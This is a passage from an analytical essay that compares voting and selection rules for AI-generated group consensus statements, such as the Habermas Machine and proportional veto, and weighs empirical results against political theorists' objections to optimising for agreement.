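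The batch must also be large enough to represent the whole distribution. The required size does not depend on the number of participants, but it grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 statements. Nobody can find their least favourite among thousands of texts, so a reward model would have to make most of the strikes, and the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of its predictions.

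### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

Chooi and colleagues object to the Habermas Machine's use of the Schulze method because the method lets even a slight majority override a minority. Minority opinions influenced the machine's statements on average across many groups, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every deliberation.

In one thought experiment, a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. A mediator draws 100 statements from it and gets one insult and 99 neutral statements, which participants regard as interchangeable. If 51% of participants prefer the insult to a neutral statement, the insult beats all 99 head to head and wins under the Schulze method. The number of neutral versions makes no difference because Schulze is independent of clones. That number matters a great deal under a proportional veto. With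 99 neutral statements out of 100, any group larger than 1% of the participants can block the insult if its members all prefer the neutral statements.

The example is persuasive because the rare statement is an insult. But the formula uses only the statement's rarity and the objectors' rankings. Suppose the model writes 99 evasive statements and one that plainly describes a water company's pollution, and 98% of participants prefer the plain one. The other 2% can block it, but the 98% cannot block the evasive ones. Schulze would choose the plain statement, which a majoritarian would consider the right result. So which rule is safer depends partly on whether a model's rare statements tend to be abusive or unusually frank.

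### A test with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues used artificial personas based on US census data. On each of six topics, GPT-5-mini played 100 of these personas, wrote one statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. Each voting rule picked a winner based on only 20 personas and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated the winner's critical $\epsilon$ using the full 100 by 100 table of rankings.

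The test used veto by consumption, from *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020), instead of the random strike-out. All voters "eat" their lowest-ranked remaining option at the same speed, and the last option left wins. This rule also selects from the core, and its result does not depend on the order of turns.

| Rule | Mean critical ε, abortion | Abortion runs below 0.01 | Mean critical ε, range over the other five topics |
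|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 95% | 0.0000–0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 88% | 0.0005–0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 75% | 0.0030–0.0040 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 65% | 0.0050–0.0233 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 45% | 0.0128–0.0460 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 58% | 0.0072–0.0108 |

The choice of metric nearly guaranteed the veto rule's win, because critical $\epsilon$ measures distance from the core and the veto rule selects from the core of its sample. A defender of Schulze could instead score the rules by how large a majority each one overrules, and the veto rule would score badly. The experiment does show that 20 people and 20 statements were enough for the veto rule to do well on the full table.

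The gap between the veto rule and Schulze is also small in absolute terms. With 100 people and 100 equally weighted statements, critical $\epsilon$ moves in steps of 0.01, so Schulze's average on abortion amounts to an objecting group one person, or one statement, over the limit. The average hides some bad cases, as Schulze and Borda each exceeded 0.14 in at least one abortion run. On the other five topics, even a random statement averaged about 0.01. One likely reason is that every persona was prompted to write a "bridging statement", so the pool probably contained few of the hostile statements a veto is meant to block.

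Borda's second place fits an earlier comparison of voting rules. In *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, Kondratev and Nesterov (2018) found that Borda and the veto core are among the few rules that give majorities relatively little power to impose a favourite and minorities a lot of power to block options they dislike. They declined to say which rule is best.

The researchers also asked a GPT model to write a consensus statement from the 20 sampled statements. On abortion, it did reasonably well with the mixed population, scoring a mean critical $\epsilon$ of 0.0055. When all the voters were conservative personas, the figure rose to 0.2313, compared with 0.0013 for the veto rule and 0.1360 for a random statement from the wider pool. With progressive personas it was 0.0095. Chooi and colleagues expected trouble with voters who lean one way, because developers train these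 models to suit the general population. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for a middle ground that "could satisfy diverse perspectives" and did not say the voters were all conservative. Describing the voters to the model lowered the conservative figure to 0.1065. Abortion was by far the worst topic; on healthcare the same method scored 0.0178 with conservatives.

These experiments used simulated people, who can agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the initial answers of people from 100 human discussion groups. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the two more closely matched comparisons. Those groups discussed a logic puzzle, so the result is only indirect evidence about simulated people ranking political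 statements. Chooi and colleagues also ran the voting rules on archived rankings by real people, including data from the Habermas Machine, and the rules came out in the same order. In that test the rules had the complete rankings, so the veto rule could not fail.

### How much does each statement weigh?

The distribution determines how many statements a group must agree on before it can block another, and so can decide the winner. Suppose there are only two statements and half the participants prefer each. If the model writes the first one 60% of the time, its supporters can block the second, because 60% is more than the 50% they need. The second statement's supporters cannot block the first, because the model writes theirs only 40% of the time, so the first wins. If the percentages were reversed, the second would win without anyone changing their mind. With the original 60–40 split, the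 first statement would win even if only 41% of people preferred it.

Treating all statements equally is also a way of weighting them, so it does not remove the problem. Chooi and colleagues point out that ordinary voting rules, which ignore what the options are, implicitly give each option the same weight. When the options are texts, the result therefore depends on what counts as a separate statement. If one position has nine wordings in the pool and its rival has one, equal weights give the first position 90% of the total.

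With infinitely many options, equal weights can even let participants veto every option that anyone likes. Suppose the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 people like only 0 while one person likes only 1. A uniform distribution gives each of those two numbers probability zero, so the participants could veto both, depending on how the rule breaks ties.

Chooi and colleagues say that the distribution must be "broadly acceptable to the voters" and suggest several sources. One is a language model before its final training, which might be politically more moderate than the finished chatbot. Another is a system that draws a random participant and writes from that person's point of view, as the experiment did with personas. This gives popular opinions more weight, which seems fair unless those opinions are prejudices. In the earlier example, a statement blames a 5% minority for a housing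 shortage. Without allies, the minority can block all such statements only if they make up less than 5% of the distribution. If a fifth of the participants hold that view and the statements reflect it, the minority can no longer block them all, so its protection weakens as the prejudice spreads.

Another suggestion is to weight statements by how much people value them, with each person dividing one unit of value among all the statements. Blocking a statement that people value highly then requires a larger group. This brings back the assumption, also made when averaging scores, that one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's.

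### Between majority rule and unanimity

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known economic case for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* starts from the costs that other people's decisions impose on an individual. Only unanimity reduces these to zero, since nobody would agree to an uncompensated loss. But reaching agreement also has costs, which rise quickly with the number of people who must consent. A rational person who does not know which side they will be on in future decisions may therefore accept majority rule for some of them. Buchanan and Tullock see majority rule as a concession to the cost of bargaining, with no special moral standing.

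On this reasoning, a mediator that makes drafting and revising easy should move groups closer to unanimity. But it reduces only some of the effort of reaching agreement, because people can still hold out for better terms. Buchanan and Tullock also rely on compensation. Neighbours of a smoky factory can pay for a filter, which leaves everyone better off, whereas a mediator can usually offer an objector only different wording.

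Rae (1975) argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that universal consent is logically unattainable, because doing nothing is also a choice and someone may object to it. The veto core partly avoids this difficulty because it always contains a statement and gives the status quo no special protection. Instead, the distribution determines who prevails when people are evenly split.

Under the proportional veto, a group's power grows more gradually with its size than under either of the other rules. Suppose seven people and three people form opposing camps, each person writes one statement, and everyone prefers any statement from their own camp to any from the other. The seven can block all three of the minority's statements, while the three can block two of the majority's seven if they agree on which two are worst. The minority still loses, but it has some control over how badly. Its reason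 to accept the result is that it had as much power to exclude statements as its numbers warranted. This does not amount to consent, but it gives the three more than they would get from a majority that always votes together.

How much this protection matters depends on what the group is choosing. Ianovski and Kondratev describe 100 people, of whom 60 rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The majority's favourite is *a*, but the veto core contains only *b*. If the options are candidates for president, Ianovski and Kondratev see good reasons to elect *a*, since 60% of the public would constantly challenge *b*. If the options are meeting times, almost everyone can attend *b*, while *a* would leave the hall half-empty.

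A joint statement seems closer to the meeting, because it is made on everyone's behalf. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) make a similar distinction for sets of options in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*. It makes sense for a buffet to include something for every group, because guests can ignore dishes they dislike. But members of a department cannot ignore a binding code of ten guidelines, so it may matter more that no group strongly objects to a disproportionate number of them. The same concern applies to a slate that an organiser presents as one document everybody stands behind.

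A graded veto has weaknesses even for joint statements. Like a ranked election, it ignores how strongly people feel. It can also leave much undecided, and Ianovski and Kondratev calculate that with random preferences, many voters and few options, half the options survive the veto on average. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the survivor with the highest Borda score, as a rough measure of welfare. A majoritarian could apply the Schulze method to the survivors instead, and the veto core gives no reason to prefer either method.

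## Does the choice of objective change what people get?

Changing the rule easily changes the winner in a worked example, because the writer chooses the numbers. With real opinions and real candidate statements, different rules may pick different winners much less often. DeepMind's researchers tried three objectives on real groups in 2022 and found no reliable difference between them.

### The 2022 null result

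Bakker and colleagues had their system pick statements by the highest average, product or minimum of the predicted agreement scores, using the same generator and reward model each time. Members of each group then rated the statements, and the researchers calculated the average, product and minimum of the real ratings. If each objective worked as intended, the statements picked for a given measure should have scored best on that measure.

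No objective showed this advantage. Across nine comparisons (three pairs of objectives under three formulas), the 95% confidence interval excluded an even split only once. In that case, the statements chosen for the average had higher minimums than those chosen for the minimum, the reverse of the expected advantage. With nine independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one interval that excludes an even split about 37% of the time, so this result probably means little.

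The researchers suspect that choosing for average satisfaction already helps the least satisfied member, leaving the other formulas little to add. That would be expected when people mostly agree, because if one statement suits every member at least as well as any alternative, no formula in the welfare family ranks another above it. The formulas can favor different statements only when members' preferences conflict. In the main evaluation, everyone who took a side took the same one on 49% of the questions, and on 63% in a second set about unfamiliar topics.

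Even when interests conflict, maximising the sum of people's gains often leads to the same choice as maximising the product. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, generated 19,657 cases in which three equally large groups each gain 1, 51 or 101 units from each of three proposals. The two rules led to different choices in only 162 cases (0.8%). When the gains could be any number from 1 to 101, the figure was about 17%. These percentages don't carry over to 16 statements on a seven-point scale, but they suggest that an experiment is unlikely to find a difference unless it looks for cases where the two rules disagree.

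The candidates also came from a single fine-tuned model. If each member's agreement varies by at most half a point across the 16 candidates, no selection rule can change anyone's agreement by more than that. There are signs that the range was narrow. On divided questions, the full system won at least mild agreement from everyone in 41% of rounds, compared with 32% for the same generator without scoring. If adding selection had such a modest effect, switching from one selection rule to another would probably have a smaller one.

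Alternatively, the reward model may have been unable to tell who was least satisfied, because it learned only from comparisons within each person's own ratings. A system that maximises the lowest predicted score would then often protect the wrong person. The experiment cannot distinguish this failure from real agreement between the objectives, so it is weak evidence that the choice of objective doesn't matter.

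### Choosing several opinions from hundreds

Hafid and colleagues compared the rules on a task where the rules' choices could differ more. They used Remesh dialogues in which 105 to 307 Americans answered questions about the right to protest. Each rule had to select a few of the 100 to 300 opinions that participants had written.

The researchers first sorted the questions by difficulty. They called a question consensual if five opinions picked at random left fewer than 5% of participants with nothing they approved of, and controversial if the random five left out more than 20%. Four questions were consensual and two were controversial. On a consensual question, no rule for choosing five opinions can reduce the share of participants left out by more than five percentage points, because random choice already leaves out so few.

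The rules differed clearly on the controversial questions. The coverage gap in the table measures how well the slate covers opinions rather than people. It compares each opinion left off the slate with the most similar opinion on it, and finds the share of participants who voted differently on the two. The gap is the largest of these shares.

| Rule | People left with nothing they approve | Coverage gap | Repetition on a small slate |
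|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | About as many as random choice, or more | Usually the largest | High |
| Bridging across political groups | Fewer than with most approvals | Smaller than with most approvals | High |
| Diversity (minimises the gap) | Few on medium-sized slates | Usually the smallest | Lowest |
| Balanced justified representation | Few, even on small slates | Smaller than with most approvals | Lower than with bridging |
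| The same, with near-copies replaced | Usually the fewest on slates of two or three | Smaller than with most approvals | Second lowest |

The most popular opinions did badly because they tended to be popular with the same people, so a second and third added few new supporters. Proportional rules avoid this by setting people aside once the slate represents them.

The rules differed on consensus, measured as the lowest approval that a slate's best opinion received from any political group. Bridging necessarily scored highest because it maximises this measure. The proportional rules scored about the same as simply counting approvals, so dividing the places fairly reduced consensus little compared with that method. An organiser who wanted one opinion that every political group could accept would still have done better with bridging.

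Diversity also wins on the coverage gap by design, so a rule's results are more informative on measures it does not target. Another weakness is that the data include votes filled in by Remesh's model. To check whether these votes drove the results, the researchers repeated most of the analysis on complete ratings from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly, using 174 sets of five people and the five opinions they had written.

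The proportional rules again left out fewer people, provided the slate had at least two places. With one place, counting approvals left out the fewest people. This follows from the measure, because the opinion with the most approvals leaves the fewest people without one they approve of, although Hafid and colleagues call the result unexpected.

These British groups were about as small as those in the 2022 test, so group size alone is unlikely to explain the null result. Two other differences seem more important. The candidates were opinions that people had written for themselves, not model drafts written to appeal to everyone, and the rules had to select several of them.

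### Writing for the least satisfied person

If a narrow batch of candidates hides the effect of the objective, one remedy is to apply the objective while the model writes. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, treat writing as a series of choices between tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions.)

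Each participant has a stand-in, which is a language model prompted with that person's opinion. If $\pi_i(a_t)$ is the probability that person $i$'s stand-in gives to token $a_t$ after the text so far, the method looks for the statement that maximises

$$\min_i \sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_i(a_t),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. Nobody could check every possible text, so the main version, beam search, keeps only the four best unfinished statements at each step. Another version, finite lookahead, tries out short continuations before it commits to the next token.

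Blair and Larson measure a statement's success by its perplexity for the least satisfied stand-in. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so lower is better. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, beam search scored 2.87, or a probability of about 35% per token. Lookahead scored 4.18, and the best of four ordinary samples scored 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine built by prompting scored 9.67, and the original machine's statements scored 15.69, or about 6% per token.

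Beam search was maximising nearly the same quantity that the researchers then measured, using the same model, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. The original machine's text also came from a different model, which would make it less predictable to the stand-ins. A second set of experiments, on five questions, reduces these advantages. Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements, and two other models also judged them. GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods on behalf of each participant, and the last column gives the worst rank that any participant gave, averaged over runs.

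| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 samples | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 5 samples | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Generating 50 complete statements and keeping the one with the best worst-case score did better than steering each token. The last two rows give the most informative comparison. Both methods chose from five candidates, one by favoring the least satisfied person and the other by using a simulated election and a round of critiques. Their perplexities differ widely, but GPT-4.1's ranks barely differ, much as human ratings barely differed in 2022. The gap in rank grew only with many more candidates.

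Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of agreement. Blair and Larson compared a related measure with 42 people's ratings on abortion and found a correlation they call "still somewhat low", though it rose when the model saw more of a person's opinion. Stock phrases are likely under almost any prompt, so a statement may score well because its wording is predictable.

One run on the Bowling Green consultation hints that the choice of objective can change what people get. The prompted Habermas Machine produced a statement calling for tenants' rights, traffic cameras and support for refugees and immigrants. Beam search produced one calling for a community welcoming to all residents, which mentioned neither tenants nor refugees but scored far better (3.29 against 14.08, where lower is better). That difference would matter to a refugee in Bowling Green, though the two methods differ in more than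 their objective.

### Evidence from city budgets

Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, offers evidence with real money at stake. Most cities use a greedy rule, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives every voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. The two rules differ much as maximising endorsement differs from proportional coverage.

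The Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares in 2023 and funded 17 projects, ten more than the greedy rule would have funded from the same ballots, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024). *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) applied both rules to 35 votes and found considerably different allocations. Equal Shares spread satisfaction more evenly among voters but lowered the average, as the theory predicts.

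The objective can also determine how much other design choices matter. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) ran four controlled elections with 1,800 participants. Results under the greedy rule changed a lot with ballot format and turnout. Results under Equal Shares, a proportional rule, stayed much the same, even when most of the population did not vote. An organiser who worries about low participation therefore has a practical reason to prefer a proportional rule, apart from any view about fairness.

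### Which rules do people find fair?

People might still accept a result more readily under one rule than another. Moore and colleagues asked participants to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals. In one case, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $51 for each of three groups, and another cuts it by $1 for one group and $101 for the other two. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201). Across cases where the two rules led to different choices, people strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product.

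In that example, the equal proposal also has the highest minimum, so preferring it does not show which rule people have in mind. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants preferred the largest total to the highest minimum. Most people may want to protect whoever would do badly, but not if everyone else would lose too much.

Studies that use only rankings have similar results. In *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambuehl and Bernheim had people choose on behalf of others whose rankings they knew. Most cared more about sparing others their last choice than about giving them their first. An earlier version of the study, *Interpreting the Will of the People*, reports that few people followed majority rule and many used rules that promote compromise. *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria* (Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues, 2023) reports the same emphasis on least-favoured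 options among German legislators. This emphasis is closer to the reasoning behind a shared veto than to the Schulze method.

Proportionality also has some support. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023), 180 students in Zurich voted on 24 projects in a fictional budget, then compared a greedy outcome with one from Equal Shares. One third read how the rules worked, one third saw how satisfied voters would be, and the rest saw how the money was spread across districts and types of project. After the explanations, participants judged Equal Shares fairer.

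These findings make it hard to argue that everyone would take averaging or majority rule for granted. But the participants were judging budgets, medical costs and abstract options, mostly as bystanders or in fictional cases. Ambuehl and Bernheim found that people's principles were stable across domains, which gives some reason to expect similar judgements about group statements. That finding doesn't settle whether people would still hold those judgements when the outcome went against them.

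### Does acceptance make a result legitimate?

Fulay and colleagues directly studied people on the losing side of decisions. A display of other people's experiences raised their trust in those decisions by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of those decisions by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to comply was smaller and less certain, at 0.34. An interview with an AI beforehand made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but did not clearly increase their trust. The display also raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed. The researchers suggest that these participants felt more invested and so found losing harder to accept.

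To put every participant on the losing side, the researchers chose which profiles each person saw. Supporters of a $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. At most one of those majorities can have existed among the participants as a whole, yet the display increased trust on average. This was a reasonable way to run the experiment, but it shows that people can find a process more legitimate because of which profiles someone chose to show them.

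Perceived legitimacy is therefore not enough to justify an objective, and its absence does not prove the objective unfair. One participant said in a follow-up interview that the organisers "must have listened" when the decision went the right way, but would not have felt heard if it had failed.

Acceptance still matters somewhat to the normative question, but how much depends on the theory of legitimacy. If legitimacy rests on consent, agreement from people who understand a rule and its alternatives counts directly in the rule's favour. If a rule must be justifiable to everyone, widespread rejection can be a warning that it isn't, though the objectors could be mistaken. An instrumentalist mainly cares about acceptance because people who reject a decision may not carry it out. On each of these views, a judgement people reach after an honest explanation is worth more than a general feeling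 of trust.

The interviews also suggest that some people want a kind of explanation that no objective can provide. Several participants did not accept majority support as a sufficient explanation for a policy. One, who had just lost a vote, said "That's not a reason" and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Deliberative democrats make the same objection to endorsement scores.

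A better test of the objectives would keep the group statement and the dissenters the same and vary only the rule that selects the statement. Organisers would explain the rule truthfully, and the dissenters would say whether they accepted the result. Fulay and colleagues did not vary the rule, so their results cannot show whether dissenters prefer to lose under an average, a bridging score or a shared veto.

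### When the objective matters most

The choice of objective matters most obviously when people are deeply divided. Blair and Larson isolated this effect in a simulation with artificial participants and a small tree of possible texts. They compared a rule that maximises total satisfaction with a lottery over statements that maximises the product of people's expected satisfaction. They checked whether any coalition could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its own choice. When everyone had the same preferences, no coalition could gain under either rule. As preferences became more polarised, coalitions could gain more by leaving the utilitarian rule, but never by leaving the lottery. In the simulated elections, the Schulze method and the proportional veto likewise differed most on abortion.

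Group size matters because a minority can be a smaller share of a large group, so its losses lower the average less. In a group of five, if one person's agreement drops from 5 to 1, the average falls by 0.8, and the other four must each gain a full point to make up for it. In a consultation with 5,000 people, the same drop for 500 of them lowers the average by only 0.4, and everyone else needs to gain less than half a point. A rule that treated those 500 as a cluster or gave them a place on a slate could produce a very different result.

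The choice of objective also matters only if the candidates differ in ways that people care about. Facebook links differ enough for bridging to demote whole topics, but when a mediator drafts 16 careful compromises, the choice of objective makes much less difference. Asking the generator for bolder and more varied statements would therefore increase the final rule's influence, and also the risk that it picks a statement part of the group hates.

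A binding result matters more than an advisory one, even if the same statement wins. Blair and Larson advise treating their system's output as material for discussion, which gives people who dislike a statement another chance to change it. Residents of Aarau whose project was not selected had no second chance that year. Binding decisions also give people a reason to exaggerate, and a rule that protects the lowest score is much easier to exploit than an average. Participants in DeepMind's 2022 study earned about £15 an hour whichever statement won, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

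## Is agreement the right thing to optimise?

The rules compared so far differ over whose support should count and how much, but they all start from a table of scores and define a good result as a text with the right kind of support. A slate has several statements instead of a single text, but the statements are still judged by how well they match what people already think. Several political theorists reject this starting point. They see discussion as a way to test opinions, and they think a group can discuss a question well and still disagree at the end.

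### The case against the Habermas Machine

Palomo Hernández reads the designers' idea of fairness as utilitarian, because the 2022 system picked the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. On this approach, preferences are fixed and the mediator's task is to satisfy them. Palomo Hernández follows the philosopher John Tasioulas in objecting that democratic discussion should give people room to ask what their preferences ought to be. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, ethics would become a matter of prediction and optimisation.

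The utilitarian label no longer fits the 2024 machine, whose ranked election doesn't maximise an average. But the complaint still applies, because an election also takes rankings as given and ignores whether people have good reasons for them. The designers, Tessler and colleagues, concede this point, writing that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of the discussion and put fair aggregation first.

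Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine's claim to legitimacy rests entirely on its output. On this reading, a session without an agreed statement has failed, so the design does not allow for people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. A discussion that ends in disagreement can still improve the arguments on both sides and strengthen the public's authority over what happens next.

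This is only partly right as a description of the machine. Its voting rule returns a winner from any set of rankings, whether or not people like the winner. The 2022 system produced statements even for divided groups, where it often failed to win even mild agreement from every member. The problem is that readers can't tell from a statement beginning "We believe" whether everyone accepts it or two people out of five reject it. A mediator could more honestly report failure when support falls below some threshold, but endorsement would still be the measure of success.

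### What Habermas meant by agreement

In their 2024 paper, the Habermas Machine's designers credited Habermas with the view that agreement will emerge in the public sphere when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), a blog post on his work, says he never wrote this. According to the post, Habermas expects many political conflicts to end in a compromise or a majority vote. He expects any political agreement to come from institutions such as parliaments, while dissent continues in the public sphere.

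The book the designers cite does connect argument with agreement, but more loosely. People who argue seriously have to suppose that they could in principle agree, "if only the argumentation could be conducted openly enough and continued long enough". Palomo Hernández explains that this supposition matters to Habermas because someone who argues in this spirit is open to persuasion, while someone who only wants to win is acting strategically. Agreement therefore guides the discussion, but participants need not reach it. In a 2022 article, Habermas even called consensus "unattainable". He also holds that the results of good deliberation are only presumed rational, so people can always challenge them later.

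If this reading is correct, the Habermas Machine optimises the wrong thing even by Habermas's standards. He asks people to be open to being wrong when they argue, whereas the machine optimises how much support a statement gets. A high score is poor evidence of that openness, since people can endorse a statement without ever having considered that they might be wrong.

Habermas publicly distanced himself from the project in April 2025 and said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), which summarises a report in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. DeepMind responded that it did not intend to use his name for any future project or service. His objection doesn't show that the mediator works badly. A designer can drop the name and defend agreement on other grounds, such as a group's need to act together,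 but can't then rely on Habermas's authority.

### Would a perfect prediction be enough?

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe thinks that AI can help people deliberate, but that generating consensus automatically raises problems about the nature of the agreement and practical autonomy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises the argument as a concern that optimising for consensus may conflict with communicative autonomy, which is roughly people's ability to speak for themselves and contest how others represent their views.

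Suppose a mediator predicted everyone's judgement perfectly and produced the exact statement the group would have written after a week of argument. A utilitarian would say the group had lost nothing and saved a week, but someone who values communicative autonomy would see a large loss that better reward models would not fix, because nobody persuaded anybody and the members could not explain how they had come to hold the view.

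The critique round is a partial remedy. But *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what people write without reflecting on the norms behind their own behaviour. A participant's critique can therefore change the text but cannot convince the mediator of anything. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that users of AI systems should be able to tell a revision made for good reasons from one made to appease them. Both kinds of revision can raise an endorsement score, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

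Still, people often delegate drafting. Members of a trade union don't lose their autonomy when an official writes the pay claim, provided they can amend it or vote it down. Participants also encounter each other's reasons indirectly, through the machine's statements. Tessler and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. The autonomy argument is therefore a stronger objection to treating the machine's statement as the end of a discussion than to letting a machine write a draft.

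The surveys leave part of the question open because the experiments did not measure how participants' attitudes towards one another changed, as Henrik Skaug Sætra points out in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Learning what opponents think is different from coming to trust or respect them, and Sætra suspects that trust and respect develop through the friction that a mediator removes.

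### Should conflict stay visible?

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe and other agonists regard conflict as a permanent part of democratic politics. Mouffe argues that any consensus partly reflects who has power, and that presenting it as the product of reason makes that power harder to challenge. She thinks democracy should instead give people ways to oppose one another as legitimate adversaries. An agonist would object to a mediator designed to end the argument, even if its participants had argued face to face for a month.

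In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026), Wichers reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict in ways that no solution can remove. On this account, democracy's merit is that it "institutionalizes losing", meaning that the losers keep their standing as an opposition and can try to reverse the decision later. Wichers argues that a system built to optimise for consensus will give too little weight to dissent. A better objective function wouldn't solve the problem, she says, because any objective favours some values before the discussion begins.

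The last step of Wichers's argument would also count against elections, which she does not object to. A ballot paper favours some values too, since it counts votes and ignores the reasons behind them. On her account, elections are different because the losers can contest the result and the rules. That is a reason to make a mediator's objective open to challenge, whatever the objective is.

Her preferred example has the same difficulty. Before Japan's 2026 lower house election, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot that explained its proposals, answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. The chatbot helped the party find voters who doubted the popular promise to cut the consumption tax, and the party chose to represent them. But even a tool that only gathers views, and is not meant to produce agreement, needs rules about which views to gather. The chatbot's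 published code included a list of blocked terms that limited what it would say on some issues.

The agonist argument gives a reason to re-examine the rise in group agreement after the Habermas Machine's mediation. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) warns about a similar measure in one-to-one chatbots designed to reduce polarisation, arguing that optimising for less extreme attitudes "risks treating weakened conviction as epistemic improvement". Someone who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" may have met a good counter-argument or just become less sure of a sound position. The rise in group agreement doesn't show which happened, although participants' reports that they felt little pressure count against the most worrying explanations.

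### The designers' reply

Tessler and colleagues define common ground more modestly than their critics do. They take the term from linguistics, where it means the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe them deeply. A statement of common ground can express shared values, but it can also take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which can set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. They add that AI should support discussion and not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective".

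This is a good answer to the charge that the designers want everyone to believe the same thing, but a weaker one to the objection about optimisation, because the training objective did not change with the definition. The ratings and rankings used to train the reward models don't record whether a person would accept a statement for the sake of a conversation while privately rejecting it.

A statement that describes disagreement could still win under the existing rule. Suppose five people discuss the voting age and the generator writes: "We agree that 16-year-olds have a stake in political decisions. Three of us would let them vote, and two think they are too dependent on their parents." All five can recognise this as true. But people asked how much they like a group statement may rate it lower because it includes the other side's view, and they could prefer a vague sentence about listening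 to the young.

A designer who took the modest definition seriously would ask participants a different question, such as how accurately a statement describes their own position and reasons. Supporters would then judge the account of the supporters' view, and opponents the account of theirs. The rest of the software, including the election, could stay the same. A vague sentence would score badly with everyone because it describes nobody's position. Until designers change the question, the reply changes only the stated target.

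### Mapping the disagreement

Another option is to produce no group statement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that discovers agreement among positions people have written from AI that generates a consensus statement for them. It favours discovery, for example by showing participants how opinions are distributed. People often misjudge what others think, and the paper cites an experiment by Braley and colleagues in which accurate charts of opinion increased agreement between supporters of different parties.

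The result is encouraging, but it brings agreement back as the measure of success. An equally accurate chart might reveal that a community is more divided than its members assumed. Anyone who judges charts by how much agreement they produce would count that one as a failure and have a reason to prefer charts that show less division.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* keeps the group statement but requires each candidate to include a "tension" line that names unresolved value conflicts. It then chooses the candidate $s$ with the highest value of

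$$\alpha\,\text{Endorse}(s)+\beta\,\text{Coverage}(s)+\gamma\,\text{Diversity}(s)-\delta\,\text{Erasure}(s).$$

Coverage measures how closely the statement's clauses resemble the contributions of each cluster. Diversity does the same for minority clusters, with more weight on those that are small, distinctive or flagged as important by participants. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. The four weights add up to 1.

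Suppose a bland statement and a frank one, which says openly where the group is divided, receive these invented scores:

| Statement | Endorsement | Coverage | Diversity | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Frank | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the frank statement scores 0.475 and the bland one 0.25. If the other three weights stay equal to one another, the bland statement wins once endorsement has more than about 65% of the total weight. The proposal acknowledges that the weights "encode normative assumptions". The dispute over whether agreement is the right goal therefore becomes a dispute over how much weight to give endorsement, which at least makes the compromise visible.

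The measures are rough because they rely on text similarity. A clause that fairly reports an objection and one that dismisses it may both closely resemble the objection, so the erasure penalty could be low for a statement that mentions the minority's concern only to call it unfounded.

### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

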